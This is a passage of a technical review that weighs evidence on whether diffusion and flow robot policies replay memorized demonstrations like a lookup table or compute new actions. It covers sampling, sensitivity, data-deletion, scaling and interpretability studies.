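Researchers have often credited the success of diffusion policies to multi-modality, the ability to represent several distinct ways of acting in the same situation. Pan and colleagues looked for it in the states where it was most likely to appear. In Push-T, they placed the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, where going left is as good as going right. In Kitchen, where demonstrators completed four household subtasks in varying orders, they chose a starting state with several possible first subtasks. In Tool Hang, they chose the moment before insertion, when demonstrators had paused for different lengths of time. They drew many samples from the flow policy in each state and found a single cluster of actions every time. In Push-T, every sampled path went to the same side.

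They then changed how the policy used its starting noise and measured success.

| Use of starting noise | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fixed at zero | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Average of 64 samples | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with a policy that chooses randomly between distinct stored chunks. The policy in the earlier example returned −1 in 60% of runs and +1 in the rest, so the average of 64 samples would be close to −0.2, which is neither of the stored actions. A policy that often made such choices should fail far more often when its samples are averaged.

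But averaging would do little harm if the stored chunks were nearly the same. In the simulated tasks He and colleagues measured, the two closest demonstrations were only about 2 cm apart, and a robot might well succeed by following a path between them. The small drops in the table could also come from the policy choosing at random for a few observations. So the result rules out frequent random choice between very different movements, but the policy could still often choose at random between near duplicates.

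Deterministic lookup passes this test easily, because a policy that always returns the same chunk for the same observation produces 64 identical samples, and their average is the same chunk. The policy can still behave differently from one run to the next, because each run starts from a slightly different scene. Pan and colleagues found this in Kitchen, where regression policies completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow policies did, even though regression uses no noise. They conclude that both kinds of policy learn to switch quickly between actions as the observation changes, a description that would also fit a lookup table.

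Pan and colleagues ran two further tests of whether multi-modal demonstrations explain flow's advantage over regression. In the first, they replaced the human demonstrations with successful runs of a flow policy whose noise was fixed at zero, so that the demonstrator never varied its response to an observation. Flow scored 0.72 and regression 0.64, compared with 0.78 and 0.58 on human data. Since the gap shrank by more than half, variation in the human demonstrations may explain a good part of it. In the second test, they added noise and random delays to a demonstrator's actions in Tool Hang. Flow's lead over regression was no larger than with skilled human demonstrations for any of the three networks, which is evidence against this explanation.

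Flow policies can learn several actions for one observation. In *MARS Policy* (2026), a flow policy learns several distinct paths in a two-dimensional navigation task, and the starting noise determines which one it takes. Pan and colleagues likewise find that generative policies learn both options when the data are dense. They argue that the single clusters arise because robot observations have so many dimensions that two conflicting actions rarely occur at nearby observations.

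*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on an artificial task that also makes copying detectable. Each observation and each action consists of 16 numbers. Only one number in the observation matters. It shifts four intervals, and the first number of the action must fall in one of them. The other 15 action numbers are random, so an output that matches a recorded action in all 16 must be a copy.

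A diffusion policy was trained on 1,000 observations with one recorded action each, then sampled 1,000 times at each of those observations. Most samples were close copies of the recorded action, and the policy missed the other three valid intervals, as one would expect from the closed-form denoiser. When each observation had ten or a hundred recorded actions, with the total number of actions still 1,000, the policy still copied but reproduced much more of the demonstrator's variety.

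The policy trained on one action per observation still produced a single action for each new observation, however far that observation was from the training data. But its actions matched recorded ones less and less as the distance grew. It was therefore deterministic without replaying recorded actions, like the network in the earlier two-demonstration example, which always returned −0.2 although the stored actions were −1 and +1.

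The policy hadn't learned the rule either, so a policy can evidently stop copying without generalizing correctly. At 58% of the new observations, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 samples fell in any valid interval. The four intervals cover 40% of the range they span, so a single action chosen at random from that range would miss them 60% of the time.

With 100,000 training observations, copying fell almost to zero, even at those observations. The policy produced all four kinds of action, although it had still seen only one action per observation. This supports He and colleagues' view that memorization occurs when data is sparse.

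Chew Chia and colleagues also trained a diffusion policy with camera images on a simulated truck-unloading task, using 2,000 demonstrations. In one new scene they illustrate, the demonstrator chose among several boxes and grasps, but all ten of the policy's samples approached the same grasp. Its outputs also became less varied as training went on. Since this policy used 100 denoising steps with fresh noise, the lack of variety isn't limited to the flow policies that Pan and colleagues studied. The researchers describe this as memorization, but they didn't compare the outputs with the recorded chunks, and a policy that computed one preferred grasp would produce the same pattern.

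### Sensitivity to small changes

The output of a strict lookup table stays constant in the region around each stored observation and jumps at the border with the next region, as in the earlier cup example. Pan and colleagues measured something close to this response to find out whether flow policies succeed because repeated steps let their outputs change more abruptly.

They selected the 100 states where the demonstrations were most ambiguous about what to do. At each one, they nudged the demonstrator's action in 64 random ways, ran each nudged action in the simulator, and gave the policy the resulting observation. For each nudge, they divided the change in the policy's output by the size of the nudge. They kept the largest of the 64 ratios at each state and averaged these maxima over the 100 states.

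| Task and input | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, positions | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push-T, images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, positions | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool Hang, positions | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Tool Hang, images | 1.65 | 1.37 |

Flow was less sensitive in every case. This does not rule out the lookup hypothesis. A table with sharp borders between its regions should be extremely sensitive at those borders, but an average over 100 states can easily miss them.

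Suppose demonstrated cups stand 10 cm apart along a line, and a nudge moves the cup 0.1 mm in either direction. A policy that computes its target from the cup's position has a sensitivity of 1 everywhere. A lookup table has a sensitivity of 0 except within 0.1 mm of the border between two demonstrations, where a nudge makes the target jump by 10 cm, a sensitivity of 1,000. Only 0.2% of positions are that close to a border, so a random sample of 100 positions has an 82% chance of including none of them. The measured average is then exactly 0, but it is 10 if the sample includes one.

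The experiment used ambiguous states rather than random ones. These probably lie closer to borders than most states do, so a nudge is less likely to miss a border than in this example. Larger nudges would also cross borders more often. But a real table contains thousands of overlapping chunks, and many borders separate consecutive frames of the same demonstration. Crossing one of those changes the output only slightly, so a lookup table could produce modest values like those for Push-T. Checking for large jumps would require the individual values for each state or, better, a scan in which the cup moves steadily from one demonstrated position to the next.

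Pan and colleagues also prove a limit on how much repeated steps can increase a policy's sensitivity. Suppose that, for each observation, the distribution of actions is κ-log-concave, which implies a single peak and a variance of at most 1/κ. Then the final action can be at most √(1 + 1/κ) times as sensitive as the velocity field. When 1/κ is 0.01, this factor is about 1.005. So if such a flow policy switches sharply between stored chunks, the network's velocity field must already change sharply.

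A diffusion policy could look up stored actions either through its denoising steps or inside its network. In the kernel example with two demonstrations, the denoising steps turned a weak preference of 1.5 to 1 into a definite choice of one stored action. That required two separate peaks at the same observation, which the theorem excludes and the sampling tests didn't find. A policy with one answer per observation would have to match observations to demonstrations inside the network. However, the theorem assumes an exact velocity field and infinitely many steps, so it applies only approximately to a trained policy that takes nine steps.

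### Staying close to the experts' actions

Having found little role for multi-modality or sensitivity, Pan and colleagues propose that flow and the two-step policy succeed because of manifold adherence: when the robot drifts into an unfamiliar state, their actions remain similar in form to what experts did nearby. To measure this, they find the training states closest to the current one, collect the expert actions recorded there as the columns of a matrix A, and compute

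off-manifold norm = min over c of ‖a − Ac‖

Here, a is the policy's action and c is a list of weights, one for each neighbour. The norm is the distance from a to the closest weighted sum of the neighbours' actions.

Suppose an action has three numbers, for the centimetres moved forwards, sideways and up. One neighbouring expert moved (10, 0, 0) and another moved (0, 10, 0).

| Policy's action | Off-manifold norm |
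|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0), a copy | 0 |
| (5, 5, 0), a blend | 0 |
| (5, 5, 2), a blend with an upward error | 2 |
| (30, −20, 0), far beyond either expert | 0 |

The off-manifold norm measures the part of an action that no weighted combination of the neighbours' actions can reproduce. A copy of one neighbour and a blend of several both score zero, so a low norm doesn't show which one the policy produced, though the similarity score would. An action that extrapolates beyond the neighbours can also score zero, because the weights can be negative or greater than one. A policy that correctly extended a rule past the last demonstrated cup could therefore also have perfect manifold adherence.

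On Tool Hang, Pan and colleagues measured this norm at 32 states reached by disturbing expert trajectories. It averaged 0.058 for regression and 0.057 for repeated steps without noise, and was low only for flow and the two-step policy. The flow policy's norms would have been zero if it had exactly copied one of the neighbours used in the calculation, but they weren't. This is weak evidence against exact replay, because the policy might have copied a demonstration that was close by its own measure of similarity but not by the one used to choose the neighbours.

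*Manifold-Stable Flow Matching* (2026) provides some independent support for the link between adherence and success. Its flow policy is designed to pull actions towards a chosen set of plausible actions, which in Push-T came from the demonstrated chunks. This policy adhered more closely and succeeded more often than an ordinary flow policy with the same network and training budget, although both did worse than the best published policies.

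Pan and colleagues state that no known mechanism explains why flow adheres better than regression. Other researchers have shown that generative models learn to project onto the surface where their training data lie, but a well-trained regression model should learn this too. Repeated steps might give the policy several chances to return to plausible actions, but only if later steps don't push it away again. Pan and colleagues also tested whether a general preference for simple solutions could explain the effect, using a linear version of the two-step policy with a penalty on large weights. This penalized policy shrank actions smoothly in every direction and did not pull them back towards the expert ones.

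Lookup would explain how a policy moves its guess towards the span of expert actions, since moving towards a stored chunk has that effect. But a network that had learned which movements are possible and computed the right one among them would also move its guess towards that span.

### Validation loss and success

Pan and colleagues also found that a policy's error on held-out demonstrations is a poor predictor of how often it succeeds. The table shows their results on Tool Hang for the two transformers.

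| Network | Method | Validation loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transformer | Regression | 0.084 | 0.18 |
| | Flow, 1 step | 0.093 | 0.06 |
| | Flow, 9 steps | 0.089 | 0.68 |
| Second transformer | Regression | 0.063 | 0.20 |
| | Flow, 1 step | 0.082 | 0.62 |
| | Flow, 9 steps | 0.080 | 0.76 |

With the first transformer, increasing the number of steps from one to nine raised the success rate more than tenfold but barely changed the loss. With the second transformer, regression had the lowest loss but also by far the lowest success rate.

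One reason may be that the loss weights errors equally in all directions. When a robot inserts a hook into a hole, stopping 2 mm early may be harmless, since the robot can continue in the next chunk, but being 2 mm off to the side may jam the hook. Pan and colleagues conjecture that precise tasks are more sensitive to errors in some directions and that manifold adherence reduces those errors, but they haven't established this.

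The finding makes the result of He and colleagues' early-stopping test less puzzling, since validation loss can rise without the policy getting worse at its task. It also makes validation loss a poor way to compare lookup tables with trained policies, because a table could be as close to the held-out human motion as a flow policy is and still fail much more often.

### A nearest-neighbour table on Tool Hang

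In an appendix, Pan and colleagues suggest that the lookup hypothesis may hold for fairly simple tasks such as Can but can't explain success on precise ones. To test this, they ran the method of Pari and colleagues on Tool Hang with object positions as input. At each decision, the policy found the five nearest training states and returned an average of their action chunks, giving closer states more weight.

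| Actions per chunk | Success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 32 | 2% |

Even the best result is far below regression's 68%, and flow did better still. This agrees with Mishra and Manchester, whose policy copied a single nearest neighbour and succeeded in 7% of attempts at the same task.

This method has two weaknesses as a test of He and colleagues' hypothesis. First, it averages five action chunks, whereas they claim the policy replays one. For precise work, an average of five slightly different insertions may be worse than any of them. Second, it measures distance between states directly, whereas they claim the policy matches observations in a space it has learned.

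The supposed exception for Can is also doubtful. Mishra and Manchester's nearest-neighbour policy succeeded in 2% of attempts at that task, while regression and flow both reached 100%. If lookup tables failed because tasks required precision, Can should have been one of their easier tasks.

Pan and colleagues conclude from the 12% that combinations of expert actions can't produce the correct action on Tool Hang. The test doesn't establish this, because it tried only one set of weights at each state, fixed by distance, and other weights on the same five chunks might have worked. A variant of the substitution test suggested earlier for Square would be more direct. It would replace each of the flow policy's outputs with the closest combination of neighbouring expert chunks and check whether the robot still succeeds.

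## Changing or deleting the demonstrations

A policy's output may resemble a demonstration because the policy copied it, or because the policy computed the same grasp for a cup in almost the same place. Changing the training data can help show which explanation is right. If the policy replays one demonstration, deleting that demonstration and retraining should make the output switch to the next nearest one, while deleting any other demonstration should make no difference.

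### The deletion test

Suppose people have demonstrated grasps with the cup at −10, 0, 10 and 20 cm along a line, and the robot faces a cup at 4 cm. The table shows where each kind of policy would send the gripper after training without one of those demonstrations. Blending means Pari and colleagues' weighted average, with each centimetre between cup positions equal to 0.1 units of latent distance. The last column assumes that three demonstrations are enough to learn the rule.

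| Deleted demonstration | Replay | Blending | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cm | 4.2 cm | 4 cm |
| Cup at 0 cm | 10 cm | 7.1 cm | 4 cm |
| Cup at 10 cm | 0 cm | 1.4 cm | 4 cm |
| Cup at 20 cm | 0 cm | 2.1 cm | 4 cm |

With all four demonstrations, blending and computation send the gripper to almost the same place, so their outputs are hard to tell apart. After one demonstration is deleted, the outputs differ by about 2 to 3 cm. The test also works when the cup is exactly where a demonstrator put it, a case in which similarity scores are uninformative. If that demonstration is deleted, replay sends the gripper to a neighbouring position, while computation still sends it to the cup.

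A researcher could test for replay without knowing how the policy measures similarity, by deleting the demonstration that an output matches, retraining, and checking whether the new output matches another one. The researcher would need to delete the whole demonstration rather than single frames, because frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are nearly interchangeable. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different policies, so the researcher would need several runs with nothing deleted for comparison. Small changes in the output wouldn't count as evidence for replay, because a policy that computes its grasps may still have learned the wobble of a demonstrator's hand and would lose it when retrained without that demonstration.

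The test is practical on small datasets. If each training run took four hours, deleting each of 30 demonstrations in turn and retraining would take five days on one graphics card. The test could start with the default grasp that He and colleagues saw when they showed their policy unfamiliar images. If the policy was replaying a stored demonstration, deleting that demonstration and retraining should make it replay a different one when shown the picture of a cat.

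In their cup experiment, He and colleagues changed the scene and kept the demonstrations fixed, so they did not run this test. The empty square in their grid resembles a deletion, but they did not train a second policy with the square filled in for comparison. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, did delete demonstrations and retrain. Both teams wanted to improve the robot's performance, so they compared success rates and not action chunks. None of these studies shows whether deleting the nearest demonstration makes a policy's chunk switch to the next nearest one.

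### Influence functions

Retraining once for every demonstration is too expensive for large datasets, so researchers often estimate the effect with an influence function. This is a formula for how much some measurement of a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more. *TUCO* (2026), which concerns the choice of simulated demonstrations, gives the influence of example z on a measurement f as

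Ψ = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the direction in parameter space along which the loss on z changes fastest, and ∇f describes how the measurement changes as the parameters change. H is the curvature of the total loss, which reflects how sharply the loss over all the training data rises as the parameters move in each direction. Dividing Ψ by the number of examples and reversing its sign gives the estimated effect of deleting z.

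For example, suppose the "network" is just the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4. The influence of the last number is 10 − 4 = 6, so the formula predicts that deleting it will lower the average by 6/5, or 1.2. The real drop is 1.5. The estimate is too low because it extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to complete removal.

That extrapolation makes the standard formula a poor detector of lookup tables. If a policy reproduces every training chunk perfectly, the loss on each example is zero. Because the loss can't go any lower, the gradient ∇ℓ(z) is also zero, and so is every estimated influence. Yet deleting one demonstration could move the gripper by 10 cm, as in the table above.

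Agia and colleagues found that a direct version of the formula worked poorly for diffusion policies. The training examples it ranked most influential rarely resembled the moment they were supposed to influence. The researchers replaced the loss with the average squared size of the network's noise estimate, which doesn't vanish when the policy fits its data. In earlier work on image models, this substitute had predicted the effects of deletion better than the loss had.

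CUPID scores each demonstration by adding up the demonstration's estimated influence on every action the robot took in a set of test runs, weighted by +1 for successful runs and −1 for failed runs. A high score means giving the demonstration more weight should make the robot succeed more often. CUPID used 100 test runs per task in simulation and 25 on a real robot.

If the policy replays demonstrations, one demonstration should account for nearly all the influence on a single chunk, whereas a policy that has learned a general rule should draw on many. The final scores can't distinguish these cases because they add up the influence on chunks from many moments in many runs. Even a strict lookup table would use dozens of demonstrations over that many runs, so the total influence would look spread out. Whether influence on a single chunk is concentrated or spread out therefore remains open.

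Even a concentrated result would need to be confirmed by actually deleting demonstrations. Agia and colleagues preferred their substitute partly because the direct version pointed to examples that didn't resemble the test moment. An estimator chosen for this reason will tend to favour similar scenes, whatever the policy does with them.

### Training on fewer demonstrations

Agia and colleagues used their scores to decide which demonstrations to remove, then retrained convolutional diffusion policies on the rest. In simulation, they used three Robomimic tasks, each with 300 demonstrations from people of varying skill. On Lift, a simple lifting task, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On Transport, when the selection also considered the demonstrations' quality, a policy trained on less than a third of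 them did better than the official diffusion policy.

The result for Square fits both a lookup table in which each demonstration covers its own small region of starting positions and a policy that computes its actions but becomes less precise with less data. Deleting an entry from a table should cause new failures mainly in scenes close to the deleted one, while a slightly worse rule could cause them anywhere. An average success rate can't distinguish the two because it doesn't show where the failures occur.

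On a forgiving task like Lift, the success rate can be weak evidence of whether a policy is replaying demonstrated actions. If the demonstrations' starting positions cover a flat area, keeping 15% of them makes the gaps between positions about 2.6 times as wide. A replayed grasp could still work across those gaps if the gripper opens wide enough.

Two real-robot tasks are more informative. In one, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin into place twice as often as they picked it up and repositioned it. The diffusion policy only ever slid the bin. But the researchers had changed the bin's weight distribution, which cameras can't detect, so sliding now failed every time. After CUPID removed or selected demonstrations, the retrained policies picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

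Simple replay does not easily explain the policy's initial preference for sliding. If both strategies had been demonstrated from similar bin positions, the nearest demonstration would be a sliding one only about two-thirds of the time, and the chance of this in all 25 test runs would be about 1 in 25,000. A policy that pools evidence from many demonstrations would be more likely to choose the more common strategy consistently. Replay could still explain the result if the test scenes looked more like the sliding demonstrations for some other reason, such as the lighting on the day people recorded those demonstrations.

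The other task was to take a book from a shelf. The robot had to pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it, and vertically if another book did. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each was more common with a different background colour. Against the background that usually went with horizontal pulling, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and succeeded in 44% of attempts. Removing demonstrations that encouraged this mistake raised success to 84%.

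This failure is consistent with a lookup table that matches scenes more by their background than by the stacked book. It is equally consistent with a policy that learned a bad rule from the same coincidence. Deleting a whole group of demonstrations can't distinguish these explanations, because it changes both the stored actions and the statistics from which a network might learn a rule.

Xu and colleagues extended the method to π0, the vision-language-action model, and trained it on 2,500 demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks. After they removed half of the demonstrations, the average success rate was 30.3%, compared with 29.4% for the full dataset. On smaller collections of five or ten tasks, removing half made the model worse. π0 had already been trained on a lot of other robot data, and GR00T, another pretrained model, interpolates in cases where an ordinary diffusion policy copies. The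 50-task result is therefore weak evidence about policies trained from scratch.

The selected demonstrations also helped models other than the one used to score them. Xu and colleagues scored demonstrations with π0, removed the worst tenth and trained its successor, π0.5, on the rest. π0.5's average success rate rose from 41.3% to 52.5%. Likewise, demonstrations that Agia and colleagues selected using small diffusion policies improved π0. The scores seem to partly identify demonstrations that would be bad for any policy, such as clumsy or unreliable ones, so they are weaker evidence of how a particular policy uses its data.

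### More scenes or more demonstrations

Adding data is another way to separate keys from values. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers. They trained diffusion policies on subsets that differed in the number of environments, the number of objects and the number of demonstrations for each. They tested the policies in eight new environments, with two new objects and five attempts in each environment.

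With 32 training environments, each containing a different object, the policies did well in places they had never seen.

| Task | Success in new environments |
|---|---|
| Pouring water | 85.0% |
| Placing a computer mouse on a mat | 92.5% |
| Folding towels | 87.5% |
| Unplugging a charger | 90.0% |

Each doubling of the number of environments or objects cut the shortfall from a perfect score by a similar fraction, roughly following a power law. Extra demonstrations in the same environments stopped helping at about 50 per environment-object pair, or about 400, 800 and 1,600 in total for 8, 16 and 32 pairs.

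Policies performed better when the same number of demonstrations came from more environments. A lookup table built from these demonstrations would store about as many movements as before, only with more varied backgrounds, so the improvement probably came from how the policy used images. Varied backgrounds would teach a policy that works as a lookup table to choose a stored movement by the position of a bottle and ignore the kitchen behind it. They would also help a policy that computes its actions, because it would locate the bottle more reliably.

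Lin and colleagues also changed the size of each part of the policy, using half of the water-pouring demonstrations from the 32 pairs. A score of 1 means the robot completed every stage of the task perfectly.

| Size | Score when the image encoder varies | Score when the denoising network varies |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Large | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A larger image encoder clearly helped, but a larger denoising network didn't. The policy scored zero when its pretrained encoder couldn't adapt to the robot data. These results again suggest that vision is the main limit on performance, although they don't show what the denoising network does with the encoder's output. Lin and colleagues suggest that even the small denoising network may have enough capacity for the movements in this task.

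The plateau at 50 demonstrations per pair does not rule out lookup. A table with more entries should contain a closer match, but the gaps between entries shrink slowly when several things can move. If a bottle and a mug can each stand anywhere on a tabletop, four numbers describe their positions, and halving the gaps takes 16 times as many demonstrations. The policy may also match scenes across environments, in which case 1,600 demonstrations could already make a dense table.

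The success rates can't show whether the policies produced new chunks. Lin and colleagues also averaged overlapping predictions, as ACT does, so the executed paths wouldn't reveal copying either. It would be useful to measure how far each predicted chunk is from the nearest demonstrated chunk as the number of environments grows. If the distance stayed small while success rose, better matching would explain the gains.

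Xu and colleagues' real-robot experiment provides a further hint that demonstrations can help without supplying the right action. Versions of π0 fine-tuned separately on each of six tasks succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, while a single version fine-tuned on all six succeeded 60.0% of the time. A robot can't stack bowls by replaying the movements for wiping a board, so any help from the other tasks must have come in some other way, perhaps by improving the model's vision. However, each separate model also made about six times as many passes through its data, so it may have done worse because it overfitted. In simulation, the joint model did slightly worse than the separate ones in scenes like those in the demonstrations.

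### When planners join pieces of demonstrations

Diffusion planners are related to diffusion policies, but they generate a whole trajectory at once instead of a short chunk. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner et al., 2022), which introduced the method, reported that it could stitch snippets of training trajectories into a new plan. *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?* (Clark and Shkurti, 2025) found that standard planners trained on small datasets mostly fail to do this.

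They built tasks in which new combinations are easy to recognize. In a maze, for instance, they recorded which intersections each path visited. The training set had 316 of the 705,421 possible paths. They counted a generated path as memorized if a single training path contained all of its intersections, and as new if it combined intersections from several training paths. By this measure, two common network designs, a convolutional U-Net and a transformer, had high memorization rates. The measure is looser than He and colleagues' similarity score, because a path can visit the same intersections as a training path without copying its exact shape.

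Clark and Shkurti attribute the difference between joining and replaying largely to locality and equivariance, the two properties that also help image generators avoid copying. In a planner, a local network uses only nearby steps of the trajectory, and a shift-equivariant one treats a movement the same way whether it comes early or late. They tested Eq-Net, a network they designed to have both properties, on routes between points that no training path had connected, where replaying any whole path would fail.

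| Network | Local | Shift equivariant | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | No | No | 0% |
| U-Net trained on shifted paths | No | Approximately | 0.4% |
| Eq-Net with position labels | Yes | No | 13% |
| Eq-Net | Yes | Yes | 84% |

Each property helped little on its own, though locality mattered more. In a real-robot task with three demonstrations, Eq-Net completed the required new combination in 77% of attempts, and the two standard networks never did.

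More data had a similar effect. In the larger maze, Eq-Net began to combine paths at roughly 56 training examples, the transformer at roughly 560 and the U-Net at roughly 5,600. The amount of data at which a network stops merely copying can therefore differ a hundredfold, so what counts as a "small dataset" for the lookup hypothesis depends on the network. As the datasets grew, the standard networks also relied more on nearby steps in the late stages of denoising.

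Whether a planner can join trajectories depends on more than its architecture. *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) describes a planner that can join them and an earlier one with the same architecture that can't. Clark and Shkurti found that the way a planner runs also matters. In their manipulation tasks, an ordinary diffusion policy, which replans after each short chunk, combined subtasks about as well as Eq-Net. A table of short chunks would produce this kind of recombination too, so the result is compatible with replay.

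Joining chunks can cause errors where precision matters. CompDiffuser, the method in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), generates several overlapping pieces and merges them. In Clark and Shkurti's maze, the overlaps often led the path into obstacles. A robot that replays chunks from different demonstrations could have similar trouble at the joins, although it observes the scene again before each new chunk.

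The planner results may also help predict how a policy behaves within a chunk. In Clark and Shkurti's experiments, each part of the U-Net's output could depend on the whole trajectory, because the network repeatedly compresses the sequence. Chi and colleagues' convolutional policy uses a similar network on only 16 actions. With few demonstrations, such a network would probably generate the chunk as a unit rather than join the start of one recorded movement to the end of another. One could check this by finding the closest demonstration separately for the first and second half of each predicted chunk. If the two halves regularly matched different demonstrations, the policy would be assembling new chunks from pieces of recorded ones, which a strict lookup table can't do.

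## Looking inside the network

A policy that blends demonstrations and one that computes a grasp can produce the same output, but they must reach it by different steps. In mechanistic analysis, researchers study a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They look for activations that carry information about the scene and test whether changing them changes the action.

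Most of this research concerns vision-language-action models, which learn from large robot datasets before fine-tuning on a particular task. He et al. made their claim about diffusion policies trained from scratch, and in their comparison on the same data, the pretrained GR00T interpolated while the diffusion policy copied. Findings about large models therefore can't settle whether small ones act as lookup tables.

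### Four ways to study activations

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict something about the scene, such as the cup's position along the table:

p = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations in one layer, w is the list of fitted weights and b is a constant. If p matches the true position in scenes that the researchers didn't use for fitting, the layer contains that position in a form that is easy to read.

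Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in a layer. A researcher runs the policy with the cup at 0 cm, saves the activations of one layer, and copies them into a run with the cup at 10 cm. If the gripper now goes to 0 cm, the copied activations carry the information that determines where it goes.

A single activation often helps to represent several things at once, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites h as a sum of a few features from a large set:

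h ≈ Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ in the space of activations and a strength zᵢ, which is zero for most features at any moment. One feature might be active only while the gripper closes on an object. Researchers can set its strength to zero or increase it and watch what the robot does.

Attention ablation cuts connections between parts of a transformer. For example, a researcher could block the action expert's attention to the image patches that show the cup, then check whether the robot still reaches to the right place.

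These methods are harder to apply to diffusion and flow policies because the same network runs at every denoising step. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) lists ten steps per chunk for π0.5 and four for GR00T N1.5. A layer in π0.5's action expert produces ten sets of activations for each chunk, and a feature may do something different when the chunk is mostly noise than when it is nearly clean. The effect of a patch at one step may also fade, because the network receives the observation again at the next step. But the model's backbone, which processes the images and the instruction, stores its results for the action expert to read at each step, so one change to the backbone can affect the whole chunk.

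### Reading an object's position

Probes can often read object positions from a robot model. Lu and colleagues trained probes on OpenVLA, a model that outputs actions as discrete tokens, and decoded object positions and actions with over 90% accuracy at most layers (reported by Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*).

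An object's position would make an excellent key for a lookup table, so this doesn't necessarily show that the model computes its actions from scene variables.

A researcher can learn more by editing the position than by only reading it. Adding δ · w / ‖w‖² to the activations raises the probe's reading by exactly δ. In the earlier example, the cup is at 4 cm and grasps were demonstrated at 0 cm and 10 cm. If the reading is raised to 4.5 cm, a policy that computes its action should move its target by half a centimetre, while one that replays the nearest demonstration should still go to 0 cm. If the reading is raised to 6 cm, the computed target should be 6 cm and the replayed one should jump to 10 cm. A policy that blends demonstrations would move its target gradually, though not necessarily by the same amount as the edit. If the edit changed nothing, the result would be hard to interpret,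 because the network might use another copy of the position.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, combines reading and editing in this way. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, its small linear edits changed which object π0.5 chose on a real robot and how it grasped the object. The edited variables must therefore influence the action. But a lookup table can also switch from one object to another. An edit that moved the gripper's target smoothly between demonstrated positions would be clearer evidence of a learned scene variable.

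Probes can also find information that has little effect on the action. In every language-guided model that Grant and colleagues tested, a probe on the late layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. They also found the 20 of 1,024 activations in the last layer of π0.5's action expert that best distinguished four tasks. Replacing these 20 with values from another task left the success rate at 100% for three of the five task pairs they tested, but replacing all 1,024 reduced it to zero for four of the five.

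### Small diffusion policies

The most relevant work on small policies, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), studies robots that learn from a few real demonstrations and many simulated ones. Lei, Liu and colleagues start from the closed-form denoiser and use a kernel to handle new observations, as Mishra and Manchester do, but their kernel compares the encoder's representations of two observations instead of the observations themselves. The encoder's output is therefore a learned key, and changing the encoder alone can make the policy draw on different demonstrations.

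Lei and colleagues tested their analysis on a small diffusion network that maps three input numbers to two output numbers. They trained it on about 30 examples from a target domain, which stood in for the real world, and about 3,000 from a related source domain, which stood in for simulation. They varied how far apart the two domains' inputs were.

When the inputs were far apart, the network did not use the source examples. It tended to memorize the 30 target points and failed to interpolate between them. When the inputs overlapped completely, its outputs randomly matched one domain or the other. At a moderate distance, it reproduced the target mapping accurately and made reasonable predictions even where it had no target examples. According to Lei and colleagues, the network had adjusted those predictions for the difference between the domains, so they weren't copies of source outputs.

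This network takes an input, unlike He and colleagues' star network, so the experiment is relevant to how a network matches new inputs to old ones. The result suggests that the network relies on stored outputs when examples are few and isolated, and on a learned rule when many related examples lie nearby. A blend of source and target outputs might explain part of the adjustment, but a strict lookup table couldn't produce any of it.

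Their robot experiments are less informative about copying. They trained transformer diffusion policies on three manipulation tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations in the target domain and about 3,000 synthetic ones in the source domain. With a suitable mix of the two datasets, the encoder gave similar representations to matching scenes from both domains while keeping the domains distinguishable. Policies whose representations were better aligned usually succeeded more often. Better alignment would help a policy whether it used the representations to look up demonstrated actions or as input to a learned rule.

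Grant and colleagues offer a smaller piece of evidence on ACT, a single-task policy that is not a diffusion policy. When they masked the part of the workspace where most of the task takes place, success fell from 100% to 10% on one task and from 78% to 20% on another. ACT evidently depends on seeing that area, which would be expected under any of the three accounts.

### Features that belong to one demonstration

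Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a more direct way to look for memorized movements, because some features may be active in only one demonstration. Swann and colleagues looked for such features in π0.5 and OpenVLA. They called a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many demonstrations, and memorized if it is specific to particular episodes. For each feature, they measured the share of demonstrations in which it was active, how often it switched on, how long it stayed on and how strong it became. They labelled a random sample of features by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest from these measurements.

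The table shows the counts Swann and colleagues report for several layers of each model. LIBERO here refers to a set of 40 simulated tasks. DROID is a more varied dataset covering 1,545 tasks.

| Model and dataset | Features | General | Share memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, one LIBERO suite | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

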